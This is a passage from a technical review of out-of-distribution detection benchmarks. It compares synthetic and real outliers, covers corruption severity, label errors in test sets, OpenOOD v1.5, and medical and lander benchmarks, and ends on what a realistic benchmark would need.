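| ODIN | 0.917 | 0.871 | 0.918 | 0.881 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.926 | 0.965 | 0.805 | 0.911 |
| Scaled cosine | 0.968 | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.949 |

These eight comparisons covered two networks, two ID datasets and two sets of crops. The frame raised the softmax AUROC in all eight, by 1.6 to 4.5 points, and ODIN's by 2.1 to 6.8 points. It lowered the Mahalanobis AUROC in seven.

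The frame could therefore change which detector performed better. On the LSUN crops in the table, ODIN led the Mahalanobis detector by 11 points with the frame and trailed it by 3 points without it. Techapanurak and colleagues tuned both detectors on outliers from the tested dataset, so they may also have tuned them to the frame.

### The same corruption in training and testing

A detector may also have been trained on the same corruption used in the test. If a developer trains a network with blurred photos of dogs as outliers and a tester then blurs photos of cats with the same software, the network can pass by recognising the blur. Bitterwolf and colleagues' network learned a similar shortcut, separating its training data by how the images had been resized.

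In *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, Efe and Temizel (2026) measured how much this kind of overlap mattered in factory inspection. They trained a classifier on photographs of correct products and on AI-edited versions with missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They then tested it on real faults, darkening some of the test photographs and shrinking the products in others.

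One version of the classifier was trained on images with similar changes in brightness and size, and another was not. Their AUROCs were 0.941 and 0.925 on the altered test images and 0.949 and 0.932 on unaltered ones, almost the same difference. Training on similar changes therefore explains little of this classifier's robustness. The effect could still be larger when the corruption itself marks an image as an outlier, because here the training applied the same changes to correct and faulty products.

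### Choosing the severity

A tester who creates a corruption also decides how strong it is. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) studied detectors for an AI system that lands a simulated spacecraft. One of their artificial faults multiplies each change in the lander's state, such as its position or speed, by 1 + 1.5s, where s is the severity. One detector predicts the next state from the current state and the engine command, and treats a large error as evidence of a fault.

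| Severity | Changes multiplied by | AUROC | Clean moments flagged when catching 95% of faulty ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.608 | 69.5% |
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.714 | 56.4% |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.826 | 39.7% |
| 0.6 | 1.90 | 0.882 | 28.7% |
| 0.8 | 2.20 | 0.927 | 17.0% |

The same detector looks weak at the lowest severity and good at the highest. The benchmark's main results use the table's highest-severity figure, 0.927, for this fault. If real faults typically change the lander's movement by 15%, 0.608 would be a better estimate of the detector's performance.

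ImageNet-C also lets testers choose how severe the corruptions are. Yu and colleagues used only the highest severity, partly to make their test harder. That makes sense for their task, predicting how accurate a classifier will be on new data. In a detection test, however, the highest severity will usually make the corrupted images easier to detect.

### When the correct answer changes

A test that counts a blurred cat as an outlier gives a detector credit for flagging an image that the classifier may label correctly. The factory test shows how much this can matter. Efe and Temizel randomly assigned each test photograph to one of seven conditions: unchanged, 20, 40 or 60% darker, or with the product 5, 10 or 15% smaller. None of these changes makes a correct product faulty.

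Two leading detectors, CSAD and SALAD, had AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.964 on the original photographs, but 0.681 and 0.623 on the mixed set. At the strongest settings, both gave most correct products a higher anomaly score than the median faulty product in an unaltered photograph. If Efe and Temizel had labelled the darkened products as outliers, these high scores would have counted as successful detections.

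The two detectors failed in different ways. SALAD lost 34.1 points, 23.3 of them because the test mixed lighting conditions whose scores were not comparable, so a separate threshold for each condition could recover much of the loss. CSAD lost 29.6 points, and separate thresholds wouldn't recover the 22.7 that remained when the test compared only photographs taken under the same condition.

### Averages over many easy sets

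Researchers often report one average over all their test sets. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.99 on each of four corruption sets and 0.55 on one set of new classes. The average is

(4 × 0.99 + 0.55) / 5 = 0.902.

The first detector looks good, although it is barely better than chance on new classes. A second detector scores 0.93 on each corruption set and 0.75 on new classes. Its average is 0.894, so it ranks below the first despite being much better at the harder task.

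The average also depends on how many sets the tester divides the corruptions into. With 19 corruption sets at 0.99 and the same set of new classes, the first detector's average rises to 0.968. If the tester instead averages within each kind of shift and then weights the two kinds equally, the average falls to 0.77.

### What detectors respond to

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to test whether detectors recognise new classes or merely a change in appearance. This required photographs of new classes that otherwise look like the ID data. They started with ImageNet-21K and excluded categories that contain, or belong to, one of the 1,000 ID classes, as well as all categories of living things, whose hierarchy is inconsistent. They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the ID classes, and six more hours removing mislabelled images. This left 31,807 photographs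 in 637 classes.

The table gives AUROCs averaged over 13 networks. OpenImage-O also contains new classes, but from a different source. In the last two columns, corrupted photographs and sketches of known classes count as ID, and the outliers come from ImageNet-OOD.

| Detector | OpenImage-O against clean ID | ImageNet-OOD against clean ID | ImageNet-OOD against corrupted ID | ImageNet-OOD against sketches |
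|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.464 |
| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.523 | 0.410 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.515 | 0.399 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.318 |
| ASH | 0.901 | 0.795 | 0.515 | 0.418 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.760 | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.263 |

ASH beat the softmax score by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but was 0.3 points behind it on ImageNet-OOD. None of the eight newer detectors in the study improved on softmax by as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD. Covariate shift in OpenImage-O is a plausible reason for the difference, but the two datasets also contain different classes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of covariate shift.

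An AUROC below 0.5 in the last two columns means that a detector tends to flag a known object in an unfamiliar style before a new object in a familiar one. All nine detectors in the study did this for sketches and ImageNet-R. For ImageNet-C, four scored below 0.5 and the other five scored between 0.515 and 0.555. Yang and colleagues conclude that detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift, but their evidence is stronger for art and sketches than for synthetic corruptions.

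A second experiment controlled for how far images are from the ID data. Yang and colleagues split ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K photograph, measured with a separate network trained without labels. At similar distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected ImageNet-R better than ImageNet-OOD, and the difference was statistically significant. The result depends on the distance measure, since another network might place different images at the same distance.

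Flagging a corrupted image can be useful if the classifier would mislabel it. Yang and colleagues repeated the test, this time also counting misclassified images of known classes as outliers. With ImageNet-C, AUROC rose from 0.555 to 0.808 for softmax and from 0.464 to 0.707 for ViM. Many of the corrupted images that looked like false alarms in the first test had evidently been misclassified. A developer would want those images flagged to prevent errors, but not to find new classes to add.

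### Easy and hard faults for a lander

An AI system that acts over time can encounter faults that no single observation reveals. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on nine artificial faults in the lander simulation, with 20 landings for each fault. The table gives the highest AUROC that any detector achieved on each fault.

| Fault | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | 0.999 |
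| Readings shuffled over time | 0.999 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | 0.998 |
| Sudden shift in the readings' average and spread | 0.997 |
| Movement scaled | 0.927 |
| Engine command stuck | 0.919 |
| Movement scaled, increasing gradually | 0.869 |
| Readings arrive late | 0.697 |
| Movement scaled only when the main engine fires | 0.636 |

The four faults that directly corrupt the readings' values are almost perfectly detectable. A late reading is harder to recognise because it records a genuine earlier state of the lander, so it looks normal by itself. The nine results average 0.89, which is a poor indicator of performance on the last two faults.

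No single detector achieved all these scores. The detector with the highest average AUROC scored 0.874, and choosing a different detector for each fault would require knowing the fault in advance. The severities also use different units for different faults, so part of the gap may come from how strong each fault was. All nine faults are synthetic, so the experiment can't show whether real faults are harder to detect than artificial ones.

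The late readings illustrate how hard it is to simulate a fault faithfully. Mittag and colleagues delayed the readings in a recording of a completed landing, so the system never had to steer with old information. It would have to during a real delay, and the resulting flight might be easier to recognise as abnormal.

The timing of the faults also inflated scores on the benchmark. Each fault begins a third of the way through the recording, but a lander's situation changes as it descends even if nothing goes wrong. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, had an average AUROC of 0.901 when the test compared its scores before and after the fault began. On landings without a fault, it separated the early part from the late part with an AUROC of 0.812. When Mittag and colleagues instead compared each faulty landing with a clean one at the same time steps, the detector's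 average fell to 0.539.

### Pasted and real objects on the road

*The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019), from driving research, compares synthetic and real outliers more directly. It tests whether a system can mark the pixels of an unfamiliar object in a street scene. Its FS Static test pastes objects such as sheep, sofas and aeroplanes into ordinary street photographs, while FS Lost & Found uses photographs of real obstacles on roads. The benchmark includes real images partly to prevent detectors from overfitting to how the synthetic ones were made.

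Pasted objects may be detectable from their edges or mismatched lighting. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) describes anomalies that fit the scene's lighting and orientation as significantly harder to detect. StreetHazards uses anomalies of this kind. According to *Consensus Synergizes with Memory* (2021), it has 1,500 test scenes from a driving simulator and 250 different anomalous objects.

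The results don't show that detectors consistently do better on pasted objects than on real ones. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports the share of normal pixels that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the anomalous ones. The baseline flagged 0.85% in the test with pasted objects and 2.52% in the one with real obstacles. OoDDINO's own method had a lower error rate on the real obstacles, at 0.06% against 0.27%, but its average precision was slightly higher on the pasted objects, at 95.3% against 93.1%.

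Besides using pasted rather than real objects, the synthetic test shows different objects in different streets from the real one. The public validation sets are also small. *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes* (2021) reports 30 images with pasted objects and 100 with real ones.

Real test sets also differ greatly in how much of the image is anomalous. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021) found that anomalies fill 13.8% of the pixels in RoadAnomaly21, a set of photographs from the web, but only 0.23% in FS Lost & Found. After excluding pixels that count as neither normal nor anomalous, a random score would have an average precision of about 14% on the first and 0.3% on the second. A gap between a synthetic and a real test can therefore come from the size of the anomalous objects alone.

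Researchers could make the comparison fairer by photographing each obstacle both on the road and elsewhere, then cutting it out of the second photograph and pasting it into a picture of the same road at the same size. Any remaining difference in the scores would be much easier to attribute to the pasting.

### Evidence from related tasks

Two benchmarks from 2025 compare synthetic and natural shifts, but neither tests outlier detection. Yu and colleagues studied performance prediction, which estimates how well a classifier will do on new, unlabelled data. They tested ten methods on 29 datasets and used rank correlation to measure how well each method ranked classifiers by their true accuracy, with 1 being a perfect score.

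For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.75 on synthetic corruptions and 0.41 to 0.51 on four natural variants of the dataset. Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods handle corruptions but do not handle many natural shifts well. The contrast is much weaker for ImageNet, where the average was 0.58 on the corruptions, 0.57 on a new set of similar photographs, 0.56 on sketches and 0.62 on objects photographed from unusual viewpoints.

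In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) studied robustness, meaning how accurately a model classifies distorted images. They point out that web image datasets already include blurred, noisy and compressed pictures, so the corruptions in ImageNet-C are no longer new to models trained on those datasets. Good results on ImageNet-C may then reflect familiarity with its corruptions rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

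Six newly designed distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from many small pictures or breaking it into bent vertical lines, are stranger than those in ImageNet-C. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, the distorted images are about 70 from a large web dataset, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. The models' accuracies also varied much more on the new distortions.

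If a model's training data includes many blurred photographs, a blurred test image may not be an outlier for that model. A corruption test that still labels the image an outlier would count a detector's correct acceptance of it as an error. An outdated test can therefore understate performance as well as overstate it.

### What synthetic tests do well

Synthetic tests come with exact labels. When a tester pastes a sheep into a street scene, the software records which pixels belong to the sheep. For the real obstacles in Fishyscapes, people had to add detailed labels by hand.

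A tester can also change one thing at a time. The table of severities shows how a detector's performance changes as a fault grows, which is hard to learn from a handful of real failures. A simulator can repeat the same landing without the fault for comparison, which is impossible with a real accident. It can also safely test rare and dangerous events, such as an engine that stops responding.

New synthetic tests are easy to make, so a benchmark can keep changing before developers adapt to it. *Pixel-wise Anomaly Detection in Complex Driving Scenes* (2021) describes FS Web, a part of Fishyscapes that changes over time and is made by pasting objects found online into images.

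Simple alterations are especially useful for exposing failures. Efe and Temizel showed that two detectors with AUROCs above 0.96 could fail on correct products after only a change in brightness or size. They make no claim about real changes in lighting, which also add sensor noise and uneven shadows. But a developer whose detector fails this basic check has good reason to investigate before using it.

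### Searching for outliers that fool a detector

Synthetic outliers can also be harder to detect than natural ones if the tester searches for difficult examples. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) start with a generator that turns a short list of numbers into an image. In one generator, the numbers control how far to rotate, shift, resize or slant a photograph of a house number. In another, they control the photograph's colours. A third is a neural network that creates new images of house numbers.

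The search looks for the outlier that seems most in-distribution to the detector:

z* = argmax over z of S(g(z)),

where S is the detection score. Always moving towards a higher score could leave the search stuck at a minor peak. Yoon and colleagues therefore make small random changes to z and accept every change that raises the score. If a change lowers the score by d, they accept it with probability e^(−d/T). With T = 1, a drop of 0.5 has a 61% chance of acceptance, so the search can leave one peak and find a higher one. Each search has 2,000 steps, and the tester keeps the highest-scoring image.

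With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, many detectors had looked almost perfect on ordinary photographs of house numbers. The table gives their AUROCs before and after the search. The CSI detector learns its features without class labels.

| Detector | Original house numbers | Rotated, shifted, resized or slanted | Recoloured | Newly generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.997 | 0.751 | 0.953 | 0.620 |
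| Mahalanobis | 0.993 | 0.747 | 0.484 | 0.169 |
| CSI | 0.998 | 0.940 | 0.992 | 0.893 |

The three detectors score almost the same in the first column but differ widely in the others. CSI may do well on altered photographs because its training uses similar alterations, as Yoon and colleagues think. It did worse on generated faces, where the search lowered its AUROC from 0.890 to 0.484.

Detectors that resisted one kind of change didn't always resist another. The score of GOOD, a detector trained to resist tiny changes to individual pixels, fell from 0.943 to 0.565 when the search could also rotate or resize the image.

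These figures measure performance on the worst images that each search found. They don't estimate how often a detector will fail on ordinary house numbers, and a generator may produce images that no camera would take. Each search targets one detector, so the detectors also face different test images. Outlier exposure and CSI each caught the images that fooled the other, so difficult outliers found by searching against one detector can be easy for another.

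### When inflation is demonstrated

The strongest evidence of inflated scores comes from removing a suspected cue while keeping the detector and the rest of the test the same. Removing the cue lowered the score both in the black-frame experiment, for softmax and ODIN, and in the comparison at matching time steps, for the lander.

A high score on a corruption benchmark may not mean that a detector is good at finding other outliers. The detector may be relying on a pixel-level cue, or the chosen severity may make the corruptions easy to detect. Testing it on new classes that resemble the in-distribution data would help to separate these possibilities, although a lower score could also mean that those outliers are harder to detect.

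Whether synthetic corruptions overstate performance also depends on the detector's intended use. If a speech recogniser will work in noisy restaurants and its developer wants it to ask for a repeat whenever the noise is loud, recordings with added restaurant noise are a reasonable test. A high AUROC on them would overstate performance only if the added noise were easier to detect than real restaurant noise. The same AUROC would be poor evidence that the system can detect speech in an unfamiliar language.

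## What a realistic benchmark would need to contain

A detector's test score depends on which outliers the test contains and on what the tester counts as a correct response. Researchers differ widely on both. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared the test data in more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent pattern. Its benchmark is the closest thing the field has to a common standard for image classifiers.

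### The OpenOOD v1.5 protocol

OpenOOD v1.5 has four standard tests, each with its own ID data.

| ID data | Near outliers | Far outliers | Training outliers | Tuning outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, scenes | ImageNet photographs from 597 other classes | 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 held-out classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | As above | As above | As above |
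| ImageNet, 200 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O | The other 800 ImageNet-1K classes | 1,763 OpenImage-O images |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | As above | None | As above |

(SSB-hard contains 49,000 photographs from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K.)

A developer first trains a classifier on the ID data, adding the training outliers if the method uses them. The developer then tries different settings and keeps those with the highest AUROC on held-out ID images and the tuning outliers. Finally, the developer evaluates the method on the test images, and the benchmark reports the average AUROC over the datasets in each group. For the three smaller tests, Zhang and colleagues trained each network three times to measure how much the results vary. They also left out the resized versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN, which contain obvious artefacts.

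No method came first in all four tests. ASH had a higher AUROC than the softmax score on the far outliers for ImageNet-1K (0.957 against 0.852), but a lower one on the far outliers for CIFAR-10 (0.785 against 0.907).

### Separate sources for training, tuning and test outliers

Every method in a benchmark should declare what outlier data it used and at which stage. The benchmark should also prevent detectors from being exposed to the test outliers before testing. In the first version of OpenOOD, some training outliers belonged to the same classes as the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues say this overlap silently turned the test into ordinary supervised classification. Version 1.5 does not allow training and test outliers to share classes.

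It does allow tuning and test outliers to come from the same collection. The tuning outliers for CIFAR come from TinyImageNet, which also supplies near test outliers, and those for ImageNet come from OpenImage-O, which is also a far test set. Tuning could therefore fit a detector to the style of a collection, even though the test objects are new. OD-test avoided this by taking its tuning and test outliers from different datasets.

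*Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* sets a stricter rule for which outliers a detector may train on. Its protocol uses 158 datasets of recorded heartbeats, hand movements, sounds and other signals. Each dataset is in turn the ID data, with all the others as outliers. Datasets of the same type as the ID data are near outliers, and the rest are far outliers. A detector tested on near outliers may train only on far ones, and vice versa.

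Under this rule, training on outliers helped much less than it often does in image tests. On multichannel recordings, it lowered the FPR95 of the paper's own method from 6.1% to 4.9% for near outliers, but raised it from 3.3% to 4.2% for far ones. The near datasets available for training in the test on far outliers were fewer and less varied, which may explain the increase. The protocol covers only part of the problem because it doesn't specify where the outliers used for tuning should come from.

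The protocol also introduces a possible shortcut. All recordings must have the same number of channels as the ID data, so the software repeats channels in outliers that have too few. A detector could recognise these outliers from their identical channels without learning anything about heartbeats or movements.

### Test outliers that someone has checked

An image that a test counts as an outlier may show an in-distribution class. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of the common outlier test sets for ImageNet-1K classifiers and counted those containing in-distribution objects.

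| Test set | Images showing an ID class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from the choice of classes. For example, Places has a hayfield class, although hay is an ImageNet-1K class. Other errors come from individual photographs, such as a picture of a zebra's stripes, or one of a flying fox with oranges in the background.

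Such errors make detectors look worse than they are, and they penalise the best ones most. Suppose a detector treats any image with an ID object like an ordinary ID image, and gives every true outlier a lower score. On SSB-hard its AUROC would be

0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.5 = 0.79,

and its FPR95 would be about 40%. OpenOOD v1.5 averages SSB-hard with NINCO, which has no such errors, so this faultless detector would have a near AUROC of about 0.90 on ImageNet-1K. Another detector could beat it only by rejecting photographs of familiar objects.

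Bitterwolf and colleagues made a replacement called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 photographs in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves and removed any that showed even part of an ID object, along with all doubtful cases. Few people can remember 1,000 classes, so they displayed a network's top five predictions beside each image. This may have made them more likely to notice objects that the network recognises than ones it misses.

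The time-series protocol could use a similar check. Two datasets on its list, FreezerRegularTrain and FreezerSmallTrain, each have 2,850 test recordings of the same length in two classes, and differ only in the size of their training sets. They appear to contain the same kind of recording, and perhaps the same recordings, yet the protocol treats each as a near outlier for the other. Two more pairs on the list have similarly matching names and sizes. A good detector should perform close to chance on such pairs. They are a small share of the comparisons, so they probably change the averages little.

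### No test classes in the training data

The opposite mistake is to leave an outlier class in the ID data. This is why Balachandran's detector at first had an AUROC of only 0.326 on memos. Two standard detectors also did badly in that test, with AUROCs of 0.555 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.634 for the nearest-neighbour score.

Balachandran corrected the test in two ways. Replacing the memos with advertisements, which the network had never seen, raised the detector's AUROC to 0.936 without retraining. Removing memos from the training data and training new networks raised the two standard detectors' AUROCs to 0.937 and 0.924.

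In the faulty test, a linear classifier given the outlier labels separated memos from the other documents perfectly, while no detector without labels reached 0.65. Balachandran turned this unusual pattern into a warning sign that can be checked without retraining the network. In a trial with image classifiers, it appeared in 18 of 20 tests with a deliberate leak and in one of 32 clean tests.

The sign also appeared in one of 24 standard pairs of ID and outlier datasets, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as outliers. Balachandran attributes this to the difficulty of the pair rather than to a leak. The sign is therefore a reason to inspect how a test was built, but it doesn't prove a mistake. It also doesn't show whether a network's pretraining data included the outliers, because it concerns only the data used to fit the detector.

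### Real outliers, graded from near to far

Testing on a single group of outliers can miss a detector's weaknesses, so a benchmark needs several levels of difficulty. For CIFAR, OpenOOD v1.5 sorts datasets into near and far groups by what the images show. This is hard to do for ImageNet-1K because it has so many classes, so Zhang and colleagues grouped those datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. Low scores on ImageNet's near group are therefore partly a result of how they defined "near".

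Medical images allow a clearer grading of outliers. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) presents three benchmarks, built from 14 datasets, that cover tissue under the microscope, gallbladder surgery and brain scans. In the brain-scan benchmark, the classifier learns to tell healthy brains from those with Alzheimer's disease. The near outliers include brains with stroke damage or large tumours, and the far outliers are scans of the heart and abdomen. The researchers discarded stroke and tumour scans in which the damage lay outside the part of the brain given to the classifier, because its input would have contained nothing unusual.

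Their tissue images illustrate why near outliers should differ from ID data in as few ways as possible. The full Mahalanobis detector, which combines several layers, had the best average. It separated one group of near outliers almost perfectly, but these images came from another species, scanner and institution. It did much worse on a group from the same scanner and institution, where mainly the cell type differed. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that its high average depends heavily on recognising changes in appearance.

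Results for each class are also more informative than a single average. On NINCO, the best detector that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested wrongly accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which they confuse with bagels. Someone building a classifier for food photographs would want to know the error rate on doughnuts, whatever the average over all 64 classes was.

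Near outliers are hard to find, so some researchers generate them. Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained an image generator with the loss

L = realism loss + λₚ · visual distance from the ID data − λₛ · I(x).

The generator therefore learns to make images that look like the ID data but have a large I(x), which measures how much several classifiers disagree about an image:

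I(x) = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is the entropy. If one classifier is 95% sure that an image shows a cat and another is 95% sure that it shows a dog, I(x) is 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.49. If both give each animal 50%, I(x) is 0, because they agree. For CIFAR-10, Mukhoti and colleagues kept generated images with values between 0.2 and 0.6.

These generated images were harder to detect than the usual outliers. With ImageNet as ID data, a large vision transformer had an AUROC of 0.914 on ImageNet-O and 0.847 on the generated images. Four transformers ranked in the same order on both sets, and Mukhoti and colleagues suggest that a separate set of outliers may therefore be unnecessary. But four networks of one type are little evidence for this, and the argument assumes that conventional tests predict real-world performance, which is in doubt. Many of the generated images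 consist of familiar patches in a strange order, so they are better suited to adding difficult cases than to replacing photographs of real things.

### A stated response to each kind of shift

A benchmark has to specify whether a detector should accept a blurred photo of a cat. The full-spectrum tests in OpenOOD v1.5 keep the same outliers but add three sets of shifted images to the ID data: 10,000 corrupted images from ImageNet-C, art and cartoons from ImageNet-R, and newer ordinary photographs from ImageNet-V2. In these tests, the detector should accept all the added images because their classes are familiar.

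Full-spectrum testing lowered the near-OOD AUROC of most methods by more than 10 points on ImageNet-1K. The softmax score fell from 0.760 to 0.608. MOS, which sorts classes into broader groups, fell the least, from 0.729 to 0.662. The highest full-spectrum result, 0.697, came from a network trained on mixtures of altered images.

The outliers and the clean ID images stay the same, so the shifted images must account for the whole fall in AUROC from 0.760 to 0.608. If they made up half of the ID data, the softmax score's AUROC on them alone would be 2 × 0.608 − 0.760 = 0.456, which is worse than chance. Readers can't see this from the combined figure, so a benchmark should report results for clean and shifted images separately.

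Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou (2022), in *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also want detectors to accept shifted images. They take one class as ID data, such as the aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, and count the other classes as outliers. They then add altered versions of the ID test images, using either 19 corruptions at five severities or five simpler changes such as rotating and cropping. Their Generalizability Score is

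GS = AUROC with the altered images − AUROC without them.

A detector unaffected by the changes scores 0, and one that wrongly flags altered images scores below 0. In one test, rotating aeroplanes by 90 degrees lowered CSI's AUROC from 0.898 to 0.521. This is unsurprising because CSI is trained to treat altered ID images as outliers.

The score can be misleading on its own, since a detector that guesses at random also has a GS of 0. The GS can also get worse as a detector improves. Khazaie and colleagues measured distances between features from a pretrained ResNet-50, then scaled every feature vector to length 1. Scaling raised the AUROC from 0.902 to 0.950 without corruptions and from 0.825 to 0.841 with them, but the GS fell from −7.7 to −10.9 points. The two AUROCs are therefore more useful than the difference between them. Despite the paper's title, all of its shifts are synthetic.

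In OpenMIBOOD, Gutbrod and colleagues take the opposite view of shifted images. Medical training data is often scarce, so a classifier may not cope with a new scanner, and they want the detector to flag the change. In the surgery benchmark, the detector is supposed to flag frames with smoke. The softmax score had an AUROC of 0.320 on these frames, so it tended to rank them as more typical than clear ones. OpenMIBOOD counts this as a failure, but a full-spectrum test would count it as a success. Which is right depends on whether the classifier can still identify the instrument through the smoke, so a benchmark should also report the classifier's accuracy on the shifted images.

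### A fixed threshold and a realistic share of outliers

Researchers usually set the threshold for FPR95 using the ID test images, but a developer has to choose one before deployment. If the developer uses 1,000 held-out ID images to set a threshold meant to accept 95% of ID inputs, the actual acceptance rate will typically be off by about 0.7 percentage points by chance. The error can be much larger if the inputs have changed since the developer collected those images. A realistic benchmark would fix the threshold before testing and then report how many ID inputs and outliers the detector flags.

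Outliers are also far more common in tests than in most deployments. When OpenOOD v1.5 compares its 45,000 ImageNet-1K test images with SSB-hard, over half of the inputs are nominally outliers. Suppose a deployed system receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are outliers, and its detector catches 90 of them and flags 5% of ID inputs. The detector would flag 4,995 ID inputs, so fewer than 2% of the inputs it flags would be outliers.

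| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers | 100 | 90 |
| ID inputs | 99,900 | 4,995 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,085 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms (1.8%) are correct. If half the inputs had been outliers, 95% of the same detector's alarms would have been correct, with the same AUROC and FPR95.

The detector still makes the search about 18 times more productive, since a reviewer who checked 5,085 inputs at random would expect to find about five outliers instead of 90. Whether that is enough depends on how long each review takes. At one minute per input, finding the 90 outliers takes 85 hours.

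For half its alarms to be right, the detector could flag only 90 of the 99,900 ID inputs, or 0.09%. A small test can't measure such a low rate well. At that rate, the 9,000 ID test images in OpenOOD's CIFAR tests would produce about eight false alarms on average, and chance could easily make it four or twelve. A benchmark for rare outliers therefore needs a very large number of ID examples, which are usually easier to collect than outliers.

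### Several fields and the whole system

A ranking from one field may not hold in another. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 post-hoc methods on their three medical imaging benchmarks and compared the results with OpenOOD's for ImageNet-1K. The table gives near-OOD AUROCs, and the medical column shows the average over the three benchmarks.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.576 |
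| Softmax | 0.760 | 0.532 |
| ViM | 0.721 | 0.807 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.711 | 0.716 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 0.554 | 0.786 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 0.497 | 0.961 |

The methods ranked in almost the opposite order on medical images as on everyday photographs. Scores based on the classifier's outputs did well on the photographs but badly on the medical images, where scores based on features did better. One reason was overconfidence, as when the surgery classifier gave its "grasper" label an average probability of 79% on in-distribution images but 94% when it applied the label to robotic instruments in operations on pigs. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and have fewer classes, which may make their features easier to model, but they leave the precise reasons open.

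The full Mahalanobis detector learns its layer weights from labelled outliers, which in OpenMIBOOD come from the same datasets as the near test outliers. This may explain part of its advantage in the last row. The single-layer version learns no such weights, so its result is better evidence that the ranking changes between fields.

Detection performance also varies between fields within medicine. ViM's near-OOD AUROC was 0.984 on brain scans but only 0.627 on tissue. A benchmark that also covered street scenes, factory parts, control systems and text would therefore need to report results for each field separately.

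Detection is only one part of a system, so a realistic benchmark should also measure how many wrong decisions remain after detection. If the classifier in the earlier example of 100,000 inputs mislabels 5% of the ID inputs, it makes 4,995 errors. Detectors A and B each send roughly 5,000 inputs to a reviewer. Detector A catches 90 outliers but flags ID inputs at random, so about 250 of the ID inputs it flags are misclassified. Detector B catches 50 outliers, but half of the ID inputs it flags, or about 2,500, are misclassified.

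A would do better on an outlier test, although B prevents about 2,550 errors and A only 340. A becomes the better choice if missing an outlier is more than about 56 times as bad as an ordinary error. That is unlikely for a pet insurer that receives a photograph of a receipt, but it might be true for a hospital that overlooks an unfamiliar disease.

### How existing benchmarks compare

The table compares six benchmarks with these requirements.

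| Benchmark | Sources of outliers | Check on test outliers | Range of outliers | Changed appearance, same label | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOOD v1.5 | No shared classes, but some shared collections | By hand for NINCO; many ID objects remain in SSB-hard | Real, near and far | Should be accepted (full-spectrum tests) | Everyday photographs |
| NINCO | Test outliers only | Every image by hand | Real, 64 classes scored separately | Not included | Everyday photographs |
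| OpenMIBOOD | Tuning and near test outliers share datasets | Selection from medical annotations | Real, near and far | Should be flagged, scored separately | Tissue, surgery, brain scans |
| Time-series protocol | Training outliers from the opposite group | Some near pairs look like duplicates | Real, near and far | Not scored separately | Many kinds of recording |
| Khazaie and colleagues | Other classes of the ID collection | Relies on existing class labels | Real, from one collection | Should be accepted, synthetic only | Everyday photographs |
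| Mukhoti and colleagues | Generated from ID data | Disagreement between classifiers | Synthetic, near only | Separate set for testing confidence | Digits, everyday photographs |

Each of the six benchmarks meets some of the requirements. Their main results all use measures such as AUROC or FPR95, so none shows how a detector would perform with a threshold fixed in advance and outliers at a realistic rate. Developers can estimate this without collecting new outliers. For each group of inputs, they can multiply the share that the detector flags at their chosen threshold by the number they expect.

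Benchmarks outside this table cover other needs. Fishyscapes includes photographs of real obstacles on roads, ImageNet-OOD limits changes in appearance so that it measures detection of new classes, and OOD-RL-Bench tests a system that acts over time. Combining these strengths in one benchmark would be expensive, so a developer may do better to choose the tests closest to the intended use.

### Objections to the idea of a realistic benchmark

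One objection is that no finite collection can represent unknown outliers. Mukhoti and colleagues observe that the set of possible outliers is infinite, and Bitterwolf and colleagues observe that nobody can draw a random sample from all the concepts a system might encounter. An average over 64 classes would therefore estimate how often a detector will fail in use only if the system encountered those 64 classes equally often.

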